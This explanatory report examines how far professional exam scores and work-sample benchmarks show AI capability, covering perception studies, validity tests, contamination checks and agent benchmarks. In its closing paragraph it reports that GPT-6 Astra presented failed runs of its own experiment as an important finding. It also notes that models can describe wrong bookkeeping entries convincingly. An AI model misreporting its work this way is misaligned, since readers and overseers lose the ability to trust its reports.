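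Wrong answers influenced people more than correct ones. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT on the survey responses and used it to predict how people would react to 10,000 random pairs of questions. On average, it predicted a 46% chance that someone would revise an estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a correct one. BERT predicted the survey responses fairly well, but these two figures are not direct measurements.

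People also seemed to take difficulty into account. In one published example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour had little predicted effect on expectations for a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer had a larger one. The asymmetry is the same in the law firm example, where one botched letter lowered the manager's opinion of the system far more than one correct letter raised it.

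### Whether better models mislead people more

A more capable model can lead to more mistakes if people misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first can only do arithmetic, and its user realises this and asks it nothing else. The second can also do advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. Its user assumes it can do all of mathematics and relies on it for basic calculus too. The second model does at least as well as the first on every question, but a larger share of the answers its user relies on are wrong.

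Vafa and colleagues used BERT to predict what people would expect of eight models, then scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well its answers matched those expectations. When they gave correct and wrong answers equal weight, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest (0.466). When they made wrong answers count 99 times as much, to represent a cautious user who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and Alpaca scored highest (0.392).

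Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences, but the differences between models in that comparison are tiny. The score weights wrong answers so heavily that it mostly reflects how confident people would have been in answers that turned out to be wrong, roughly 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. It also largely ignores how many wrong answers each model gives, so it doesn't show that GPT-4's users would make more mistakes overall. More worryingly, people would have been too confident in the wrong answers of every model, large or small.

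### Wording and news

Most people learn about exam results from articles, so how writers describe AI might matter too. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the common worry that describing AI in human terms distorts people's views of it. In the study, 815 US residents answered questions about AI before and after reading a set of articles.

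Most participants read articles about either language models or recommendation systems, which came in two versions. For instance, one version said that nobody fully understands how models "think", while the other referred only to "the mechanisms behind them". Another group of 97 read articles that warned of catastrophic risks from AI.

The human-like wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the data for both technologies, the results favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. The outcomes included who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether AI will match doctors and teachers, and whether it is good for society. For the 12 outcomes, the results were about 4 to 9 times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one.

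The warnings, by contrast, made readers more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but did not shift the combined measure of beliefs about whether AI will replace human workers. One reading session can therefore change some opinions, though here the content mattered more than the style.

These results are compatible with the experiment with Morgan. Hou and colleagues changed only the wording of articles and asked about broad opinions, while Dreyfuss and Raux changed how the AI appeared and asked participants to assign specific tasks to it. People's overall view of AI could stay the same while their predictions about particular tasks changed.

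Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, studied the effect of good news about AI. They surveyed 1,491 adults from a nationally representative US panel in March and April 2024. Each participant read three short texts, on language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI and half about other scientific advances. All participants then rated how much they trusted each development.

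People trusted the AI developments less in all three areas. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in dating. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small and one of 0.8 is large.

However, the texts differed in much more than whether they involved AI. In the dating pair, one group read about chatbots that offer companionship, while the other read about what romantic love does to the brain. Readers could easily trust a chatbot companion less than a finding about brain chemistry, even if the companion used no AI. The medical texts make a fairer comparison because both described new ways to deal with cancer. The gap was smallest for this pair and came mainly from women, whose trust in the AI development was about 0.35 standard deviations lower than in the alternative. Among men there was almost no difference.

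Nikolova and Angrisani measured trust only after people had read the texts, so their results can't show whether the AI news raised or lowered it. Trust also differs from a capability estimate. Participants given the AI text on medicine read that the system detected abnormal cells faster and more accurately than traditional methods. They could believe that and still not trust the system, for example because they worried about who would take responsibility for a missed cancer.

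### The missing test of exam headlines

None of these studies compares people who saw an exam headline with people who did not, and it is unclear whether anyone has run that experiment. Hou and colleagues came closest, though unintentionally. The articles on language models in their study reported that OpenAI's o1 model had scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, while earlier models had solved 13% of the problems. Both versions included these figures, so the study could not isolate their effect.

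Hou and colleagues asked participants both before and after reading whether AI would be as good as doctors at managing medical treatment within 10 to 20 years. Neither group that read about language models clearly changed its answers. This fits the finding that people don't generalise much between unrelated subjects. It is weak evidence, though, because the articles also stressed how little researchers understand about these models, which may have offset the effect of the impressive score.

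A proper test would randomly assign people to different descriptions of the same result. One group might read that GPT-4 passed the bar exam, another that it scored at the 90th percentile, and a third that it ranked at the 68th percentile among July candidates, while a fourth would read nothing about exams. Participants would then estimate the system's chance of completing specific legal tasks, and the researchers would compare those estimates with its performance. A test run now would probably understate the original effect, because many participants would already have heard that AI can pass the bar exam.

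### What people believed in 2026

Surveys can show what people believe about AI, but not why. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compares the company's staff with US adults. In August, the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but differed sharply about the future. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

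The agreement between the public and Anthropic's staff about AI's present abilities is some evidence that years of headlines about exam results have not left the public far more impressed by AI than the people who build it. Both groups could still be wrong. Anthropic's staff know the technology well, but they work for a company that benefits if people expect a lot from it.

Outside experts gave much later dates for a broader milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events.

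These answers are compatible with those of Anthropic's staff, because making a single brilliant discovery is very different from working reliably in every office job. Someone who expects AI's abilities to be uneven could easily believe that the discovery will come decades earlier. That order might seem odd to someone who assumes that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI, since far fewer people can make a Nobel-level discovery than can do good professional work.

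Neither survey polled legislators or officials as a group, and no survey of this kind can measure how much exam news contributed to people's beliefs. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of those who remember the bar exam story think AI gives good legal advice, compared with 40% of everyone else. The story might have persuaded them, but people who follow AI news also tend to use chatbots more, and their own experience could explain the whole difference. Or they might have remembered the story because they were already impressed by AI.

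Comparing surveys from before and after the announcement of GPT-4's bar exam score would not show how the score itself affected opinion. OpenAI announced the score on the day it released the model, so any change in opinion after March 2023 could have come from reading about GPT-4 or from using it.

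## Statistical tests of whether an exam score means the same for AI as for people

People would make fewer mistakes when judging AI systems by human standards if an exam score meant the same for a model as for a person. Exam boards and psychologists use established methods to check what a test measures, and several research teams have recently applied these methods to language models.

### Why the same exam can support weaker conclusions

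A licensing exam can cover a large field with a few hundred questions because candidates resemble one another. They have taken similar courses, cannot memorise thousands of past questions word for word, and mostly find the same questions hard. Examiners can therefore leave out simple tasks that nearly every candidate can do.

What an exam leaves out matters more for a model than for a person. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a maths exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would do with larger numbers, which language models struggle with. Exams also rarely repeat a question in different words. A person who can answer one version can usually answer the others, but small changes in wording can change a model's answer.

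In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) see no compelling reason to assume that licensing exams serve the same purpose for models as for people. Examiners have refined these exams over decades by observing human candidates, and researchers have compared doctors' USMLE scores with their later professional success. That evidence is about people, so interpreting a model's score requires separate evidence.

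### Twelve model configurations take four Spanish exams

Spain uses yearly multiple-choice exams to decide which graduates in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy can train as specialists. In 2026, it admitted 34,553 candidates to compete for 12,366 places. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave that year's exams to GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and to Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. They ran each of these six setups once with a neutral prompt and once with an "expert" prompt, for 12 configurations in total.

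Judged by total score, the best models would be outstanding candidates. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort did best, answering 795 of the 839 valid questions correctly (94.8%) and missing one of the 203 in medicine. The average human candidate scored 65% in medicine, 61% in pharmacy and 56% in nursing, if blank answers count as wrong.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues then ranked the 828 questions with complete data from hardest to easiest, once for candidates and once for AI, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They ignored blank answers when calculating difficulty for candidates, and measured difficulty for AI as the share of the 12 configurations that answered each question correctly.

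| Exam | Candidates' average | Models' average | Correlation in item difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 67.7% | 95.9% | 0.30 |
| Nursing | 61.7% | 92.9% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 55.2% | 89.8% | 0.49 |
| Pharmacy | 65.6% | 94.6% | 0.38 |
| All four | 62.5% | 93.2% | 0.40 |

The overall correlation of 0.40 is higher than those the US medical examiners found for ChatGPT, but they used one model's answers, which are a noisier measure of difficulty than a panel's average.

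### The ceiling effect and the simulation

All 12 configurations correctly answered the same 668 of the 828 questions (80.7%), so those questions are equally easy for AI, however much their difficulty varies for people. This ceiling effect would lower the correlation even if the models were simply stronger candidates, so a correlation of 0.40 does not by itself show that questions are hard for AI for different reasons than for people.

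To find out by how much, García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated a panel of models for which that was true. They assumed that

log-odds of a correct answer for AI = log-odds for candidates + Δ

where the odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and Δ is an advantage that is the same on every question. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the advantage multiplies the odds by ten. A question that 20% of candidates answer correctly would then have a 71% success rate for AI, one at 50% would have 91%, and one at 90% would have 99%. The exam would be much easier for the models, but the questions would stay in the same order.

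The researchers chose Δ so that the simulated panel's average score matched the real panel's. They also built the observed ceiling into the simulation, which they ran 2,000 times. The expected correlation was 0.63, with 95% of runs between 0.59 and 0.66 and none as low as 0.40. Two other, more complex versions of the simulation, one of which allowed for lucky guesses, led to the same conclusion.

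The simulation also predicted about 51 questions that fewer than half of candidates would answer correctly but every configuration would, whereas the actual number was 147. On every question that at least 80% of candidates answered correctly, most configurations also succeeded. The simulation reproduces this second result, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI and people differ. A reader who assumed that exam questions hard for people are also hard for AI would underestimate AI on many of the hard questions, but would be right to expect success on the easy ones. The evidence for that expectation covers only questions that the examiners thought worth asking.

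The make-up of the panel may explain part of the difference between 0.40 and 0.63. The 12 configurations use only four models from two companies, so when GPT-5.2 lacks a piece of knowledge, up to six configurations can miss the same question. A simulation with a single scale of difficulty leaves out these shared gaps. A handful of top human candidates would also have gaps that don't follow the average difficulty. Comparing the models with them would be fairer, but the researchers had only totals for all candidates, not individual answers.

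The models' errors were fairly similar to people's. In 63.7% of their 672 errors, the models chose the wrong option that was most popular with human candidates. If they had picked among the wrong options in the same proportions as people, the figure would have been 64.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers devised this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs to be repeated. Always choosing the longest option, a well-known test-taking trick, would have scored 34.6%, against 25% for guessing, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the models' success depended on such cues.

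García-Hidalgo and colleagues studied one year's exams in one format and ran each configuration once, so they cannot say how much the results would vary from run to run. They did not check for contamination. Their simulation rules out a uniform advantage, but other explanations with a single scale of difficulty remain possible. They also tested a chatbot run by their funder, Healthcademia, but left it out of the main comparison. They conclude that a high score is not equivalent evidence of professional competence, and add that they measured neither clinical performance nor whether the exams are valid for people.

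### Changing the questions

Perturbation tests change a question's wording or format but not its substance. If a model's score then falls sharply, the original score depended partly on that wording or format.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. All six models scored lower on the changed questions. Scores fell least for the two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. The other four fell by between 26 and 38 percentage points, with Llama 3.3 70B dropping from 81% to 43%.

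Bedi and colleagues see this as a sign that the models rely on familiar answer patterns. But the change also makes the questions harder to reason through. A candidate who knows that reassurance is the right treatment can pick it immediately if it is listed, but otherwise has to be sure that every other option is wrong. No human candidates took the changed questions, so nobody knows how many points a medical student would have lost. The sample is also small, and DeepSeek-R1's drop amounts to six questions.

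The most recent large test, *From Small to Large* (September 2026), gave 12 models 2,576 medical questions with and without answer choices. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the free-text answers matched the official answers, and a human expert agreed with 49 of 50 sampled judgments. Without the choices, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna remained the best model, but the published figures imply that its accuracy fell from about 90% to about 66%. The largest drops were 40.0 and 37.6 percentage points, for MedGemma 4B and 27B, two models that Google had specialised for medicine.

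The 60% pass mark applies to multiple-choice questions, and people would also score lower without the options, so the 50.9% average does not show that the average model fails. Some questions may also have several defensible answers without the options, and the judge accepted only the official one. Comparing the models with each other is more informative. Each company's larger model led its smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 without them, so multiple-choice exams make small models look closer to large ones than they are. This matters to a hospital that wants a model small enough to run on its own computers.

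Other tests show that the effect on a model's score depends on what researchers change in the questions. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, scored 66% on health questions whether they used professional or everyday terms, but 58% when the researchers added false information. Adding false information changes more than the wording, so the lower score is closer to a test of whether a model detects false claims in what a user writes.

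Follow-up messages can also change a model's answer. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025), one kind of follow-up lowered GPT-4.1's performance on MedQA questions by only 3.2% on average, while another kind lowered the smaller GPT-4.1 mini's by 44.6%. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. In a probe that used contradictions, GPT-5 reversed a correct judgment in 9 of 40 cases, and in five of those it was the only model to do so. When the task was to recognise the most urgent problem, each of the four models reversed only about 5% of its judgments. An exam score would not have revealed GPT-5's particular problem with contradictions.

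### Checking for memorised questions

A perturbation test can suggest that a model has memorised questions, but contamination checks look for this directly. The simplest search the training data for copies. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each exam question, picked three random strings of 50 characters and looked for exact matches. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called this method superficial because it would miss a copy with changed names and numbers.

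Narayanan and Kapoor instead compared GPT-4's performance on old and new problems, using easy Codeforces programming problems published at different times in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those published before 5 September but none published after 12 September. Its training data ended that month. OpenAI had used recent problems for its own published Codeforces score, so memorization did not inflate it. Narayanan and Kapoor could not repeat the test on OpenAI's other exams because they knew of no clean way to divide the questions by date.

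*From Small to Large* showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the missing question, a method that needs neither dates nor training data. Qwen 3.7 Plus produced a match for 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna for 25.9%, and the weakest model for 9.3%. A model might have seen those questions before or worked them out from an unusual set of options. The best models would be better at both, so the match rates alone cannot show how much was due to memory.

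The researchers therefore compared each model's accuracy on the questions it could reconstruct with its accuracy on the rest. With the options shown, models scored an average of 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct. Even if memory caused that whole gap, it would add only about two points to a top model's overall score, because it would affect about a quarter of the questions. This estimate could be too low, since a model may have seen a question in training and still be unable to reproduce it. But memorised questions would have to be far more common than the test suggests to account for scores above 90%.

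### Fourteen Korean licences

New exams are another defence against contamination. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, collected 2,822 questions from the latest Korean licensing exams for 14 professions and plan to replace them every year. They found no copies of the questions in a large public collection of Korean web text, but they could not search AI companies' private training data.

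They also applied the official pass rules as closely as they could. For most licences, a candidate needs an average of 60% and at least 40% in every subject. The second condition makes the number of passes hard to predict from the average score.

| Model | Questions correct | Licences passed |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 78.1% | 10 of 14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 77.7% | 12 of 14 |
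| GPT-4.1 | 73.0% | 10 of 14 |
| Grok 3 | 68.4% | 7 of 14 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68.1% | 4 of 14 |

Several leading models met the criteria for most of the medical licences and failed nearly all of the legal ones. Hong and colleagues attribute this difference to the detailed knowledge of Korean law that the legal exams require. Medicine varies less from country to country, so a model can apply much of what it learned from English texts. They also found that results on tests translated into Korean were very different from results on real Korean exams, especially in law.

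These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably pass more of the exams. Still, results are so uneven that a headline claiming AI passes professional exams can be true of medicine but false of law, even for the same model in the same country. A US bar result is also weak evidence of whether a model knows Korean law.

### The case that exams flatter language models

In the days after GPT-4's release, Narayanan and Kapoor made a broader argument that would apply even to an exam no model had ever seen. They pointed out that any two bar exam questions are more like each other than like the tasks lawyers do at work. A model trained on many similar questions can therefore answer new ones with shallower reasoning than a person would need. They also argued that professional exams give too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills, and so "overemphasize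 precisely the thing that language models are good at".

Results from exams that test judgment loosely fit this argument. *Artificial Professionalism* tested six models on a UK practice paper for doctors about professional dilemmas, such as when to involve a senior colleague. The models scored between 59% and 71%, far below their scores on medical knowledge. But the researchers gave marks only for options placed in exactly the right position, while the real exam gives partial credit for near misses. Earlier studies of ChatGPT on similar tests reported 76% and 78%. Strict marking could explain much of the difference.

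Alaa and colleagues tested more directly whether exam performance carries over to practice. They took a set of MedQA questions and matched each one with ten patients at a large academic hospital whose doctors had recorded the same drug or diagnosis in their notes. They then checked whether models that answered the exam question correctly also got the matching cases right.

GPT-4 scored 71% on the exam questions and 28% on the real patient cases. It scored 29% on cases that matched questions it had answered correctly, so a correct exam answer was almost useless for predicting success with a similar patient. For the other six models, a correct exam answer raised accuracy on the matching cases by 3 to 14 points. Across all seven models, the correlation between accuracy on the exam and on the patient cases was about −0.06, so models with higher exam scores did no better on the patient cases.

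This result strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but seven models are too few to estimate a correlation well, and all of them are now old. GPT-4 often gave no answer when it read real notes, so its 28% partly reflects how often it responded. Two patients with the same diagnosis can also be very different, so the matching may have paired an easy exam question with a difficult case. Alaa and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration of how hospitals could validate tests, and it is more convincing for that purpose than as evidence about today's models.

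### What different tests have in common

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. The research group Epoch AI compared 17 AI tests and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was still 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as coding and mathematics. If exams measured only skill at taking exams, their scores should not correlate with scores on such different tasks.

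Statisticians look for the source of such patterns with factor analysis, which estimates how much of the variation in many scores a few hidden quantities could explain. Psychologists developed the method to study human intelligence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation across ten tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a share of 90% in a smaller analysis of 19 models and five tests. It also reports an exception to the pattern, a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge.

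It is less clear what the common factor represents. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it mostly reflects model size. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, taller children read better because they are older, but height would be useless for comparing readers in the same class. Similarly, a sample that includes both very small and very large models will show strong correlations between almost any two tests. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that a simple analysis of Kearns's data finds one factor that follows model size and explains 72% of the variation the tests share. When Kearns built size into the analysis separately, the dominant factor disappeared, and the new statistical model better predicted results on tests not used to fit it.

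Epoch AI cautions that correlations are also higher when the data span many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A rise in exam scores from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 is therefore good evidence of broad improvement, but a two-point gap between current models is much weaker evidence of a difference in general ability, particularly when all of them score close to the maximum. Models of similar general ability can also have different strengths. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a smaller second factor, of borderline statistical significance, that seemed to combine strength in multi-step computer tasks with weakness in vision and perhaps mathematics.

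Even a perfect rank correlation between models' exam scores and their performance at work would show only the order of the models, not how well any of them does the work. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on a bar exam, and draft 5%, 10% and 20% of contracts to a usable standard. The exam ranks them perfectly, but four out of five of the best model's drafts are unusable. Examiners can set a pass mark for people using long experience of what candidates at that level can do. Nobody has comparable experience with models, so the same mark doesn't give the same assurance about a model.

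Few test designers provide the evidence that would fill this gap. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 AI tests published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to, and 31.2% compared the test with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the tests used complete real-world tasks, while 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing material. Just 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, so readers of most papers could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

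The common factor is therefore only a partial answer to Narayanan and Kapoor. It is good reason to reject their claim that exam results tell people "very little" if the question is whether one generation of models is more capable than the last. It is much less useful to an employer deciding whether a model is good enough for a particular job, where a test closer to the job seems to be a better guide. *One Capability or Many?* describes how well different tests predicted ten models' scores on GDPval, a set of tasks modelled on professional work. Tests designed around particular occupations did as well as or better than general ones in most comparisons.

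## Tests of AI systems on samples of professional work

A work-sample test uses tasks taken from an occupation or closely resembling its work. Leading AI systems have scored from under 3% to about 85% on such tests, depending on the tasks and how graders mark them. In all the tests described here the system worked alone, so the scores don't measure how well a professional would do with its help.

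### Diagnosing simulated patients

In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. According to the company's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, the system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

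In a simulated case, an AI system has to obtain the patient's findings itself, whereas an exam question usually contains every finding the candidate needs. If the system never asks about foreign travel, it may miss the possibility of malaria. It also has to decide when it has enough information to stop ordering tests.

A simulation still leaves out much of a doctor's work. Real patients forget symptoms, play down how much they drink and misunderstand questions. A doctor can press on an abdomen, or notice that someone looks worse than they did an hour ago. The score also covers only the diagnosis, not choosing a treatment or checking that it is working.

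Microsoft had announced a similar result in June 2025, when *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* adds that the test used 304 cases and 21 American and British doctors, and questions whether a system that finds rare diseases can also recognise common ones. A system that is quick to suspect rare diseases could order needless tests for ordinary patients. The emergency cases in the 2026 study partly answer this objection, because MAI-DxO's lead there was still large, though it was 33 percentage points instead of 47.

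MAI-DxO's score on the journal's cases barely changed between the two studies, while the physicians' score rose from at most 21% to 36%. Reference materials may explain some of the rise, though the doctors and cases may also have differed. MAI-DxO was therefore more than four times as accurate as the doctors in 2025 but 2.3 times as accurate in 2026. GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam similarly fell when Martínez changed the reference group. The 2026 study also compared MAI-DxO with generalists, who would normally refer a patient with a baffling illness to a specialist.

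The practising physicians had already passed their licensing exams, yet as a group they got only 47% of these fairly typical cases right. A low score on a work sample therefore does not show that a system is worse than a professional unless professionals have tried the same tasks.

### Legal and accounting work

The bar exam claim was about GPT-4's rank among human candidates, but tests of legal work mostly measure how much of a task an AI agent can complete. An agent is a system that uses software and works through many steps on its own. *APEX-Agents* (2026) contains 480 tasks, split evenly between law, banking and consulting. The tasks are set in 33 simulated workplaces, each with its own software and files, and professionals based the tasks on those files.

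The agent has to find the relevant facts among mostly irrelevant documents, which is closer to a lawyer's problem than a bar question is. GPT-4 struggled with a simpler version of this problem when it missed the key rule in Barros, Moore and Barros-King's property law exam. In January 2026, the two open-source models in *APEX-Agents* scored under 5% across the three jobs, much lower than the closed models.

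According to *ShellBench* (2026), which compares several tests of this kind, an AI judge marks the *APEX-Agents* tasks against rubrics, and the results include a measure called Pass^8. This measure counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all eight attempts. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every attempt would score 43%. That score would be more useful than the 90% figure to a law firm that plans to use an agent for the same job every week.

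A newer test, GDPx, has 206 tasks across eleven fields that its creators consider most valuable for advanced AI, including law and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. A regulator of lawyers would need the legal results separately, because a model can lead overall and still be weak in one field.

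GPT-4 averaged 85.1% on accounting exams in 2023, but tests of AI on real accounting work are still scarce. Exam scores are a particularly poor substitute for such tests because exam questions are independent, so a mistake loses only one mark. In bookkeeping, a payment entered in the wrong account in January can distort every balance until someone finds it. A model with a 99% chance of entering each transaction correctly would have only a 37% chance of recording 100 transactions without an error, assuming its errors were independent. Tax returns have the same problem, since one wrong figure can carry through to the tax due.

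*AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, from the automation software company Zapier, shows how a test could check for such errors. Each task takes place in a small simulated company with customer records, inboxes and spreadsheets. Zapier scores only the data that the agent leaves behind, not what the agent says about its work. Some of the records are deliberately misleading, according to *ShellBench*. The best model on the human resources tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 43%. This scoring method would also suit bookkeeping well, because a model can describe its entries convincingly even when they are wrong.

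### The Berkeley study

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these tests and, despite its name, uses projects as its tasks. The study, led from the University of California, Berkeley, collected 1,490 tasks from 55 fields of work that people do on computers. Experts submitted projects they had already finished, many of which had taken them days or weeks. The researchers released only about a tenth of the tasks to limit contamination.

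Scripts grade most of the work by comparing files, measurements or figures with the expert's version. AI judges answer narrow yes-or-no questions about outputs that a script can't easily check, such as video clips. Many tasks also have a condition that the agent must meet to score anything. In machining, for example, the agent can score zero if its cutting path would cause a collision.

The researchers tested agents on 152 public tasks in three tiers of difficulty, with a few counted in two tiers. An agent could earn partial marks but passed a task only with full marks. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, which had the highest overall pass rate, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each ran in its developer's coding tool.

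| Tier | Tasks | GPT-5.5 passed | GPT-5.5 average mark | Fable 5 passed | Fable 5 average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% | 34.3% | 63.4% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% | 20.9% | 34.1% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2% | 0% | 5.2% |
| All tasks | 152 | 24.0% | – | 22.0% | – |

These results made headlines in July 2026. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported that AI models scored below 25% on job tasks, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) appeared five days later. Both figures match the pass rates. But GPT-5.5's average mark across the three tiers works out at about 42%, which a headline could have reported just as accurately.

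The pass rate also depends on how many very hard tasks the researchers included. About a quarter of the tasks are in the hardest tier, where most agents pass none, according to Sun and colleagues. Without that tier, GPT-5.5 would have passed about 31% of the remaining tasks.

The claim "far from human level" is harder to justify from these numbers, because the main results include no score for people. Each task is graded against the work of the expert who set it, so that expert passes by definition. Another professional might submit equally good work that the script rejects, or might not finish within the five hours that agents had. The study gives good evidence that agents rarely completed such projects, but not good evidence of how far they were behind people.

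GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both averaged about 50–55% on legal and business tasks, the most relevant result for law. GPT-5.5's predecessor, GPT-5.2, had answered 93.5% of the multiple-choice bar questions correctly in Descrybe's test.

Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. About three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, and the researchers concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of specialised knowledge. Models of that generation score over 90% on licensing exams, so the missing knowledge is probably of a different kind, such as which program an architect would use for a drawing and what the finished drawing should contain. Professionals learn much of this on the job, and written exams seldom test it.

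### Freelance projects and GDPval

The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects, such as product designs, floor plans, animations and data analysis, that a paid professional has already completed. Human graders compare the AI system's work with the professional's. The index reports the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. The newest published results, from less than a year after the index's release, are 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5.

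The percentages fit a total of 240 projects, which would mean that Fable 5 succeeded on 38 and the first leader on 6. With so few projects, Fable 5's true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 21%, but chance can't explain a rise from 6 to 38. Better software probably explains some of the rise. For the latest tests, the center gave models over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work until it improved. It also allowed Fable 5 $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

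The center tried to replace the human graders with an AI judge, which it adjusted until the judge's results on older models matched the graders'. On newer models the judge was far too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, when the human graders had passed 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but a grader had to open the 3D file to notice that the model itself was crude and misshapen.

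The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so AI grading can show which of two models is better even when it exaggerates how good both are. The AI-graded scores in *APEX-Agents* might also be too high, although legal documents are easier for a language model to inspect than 3D files.

OpenAI's GDPval also compares AI work with professionals' work, but on tasks from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to the US economy. Experts see both versions without knowing who made them and say which they prefer. Their preferences directly measure whether a system's work looks as good as a professional's to someone in the field, which exam scores don't measure. They are less informative about how much damage the AI's work could do when experts prefer the professional's. If experts preferred an AI's memos 60% of the time, the other 40% might be slightly worse or might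 contain mistakes that would make a client lose a lawsuit.

OpenAI also tried automatic grading for GDPval. The Center for AI Safety reports that the automatic grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and that OpenAI did not consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Its researcher Anson Ho first tried this in February 2026, and AI failed every task. In October the group ran a larger test of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

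*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that work by the two best-performing models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for a human employee's work. The paper counts this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

A partial score can overstate a model's ability, as a mistake by GPT-6 Astra shows. The model ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, and someone who read only the write-up could have believed it.

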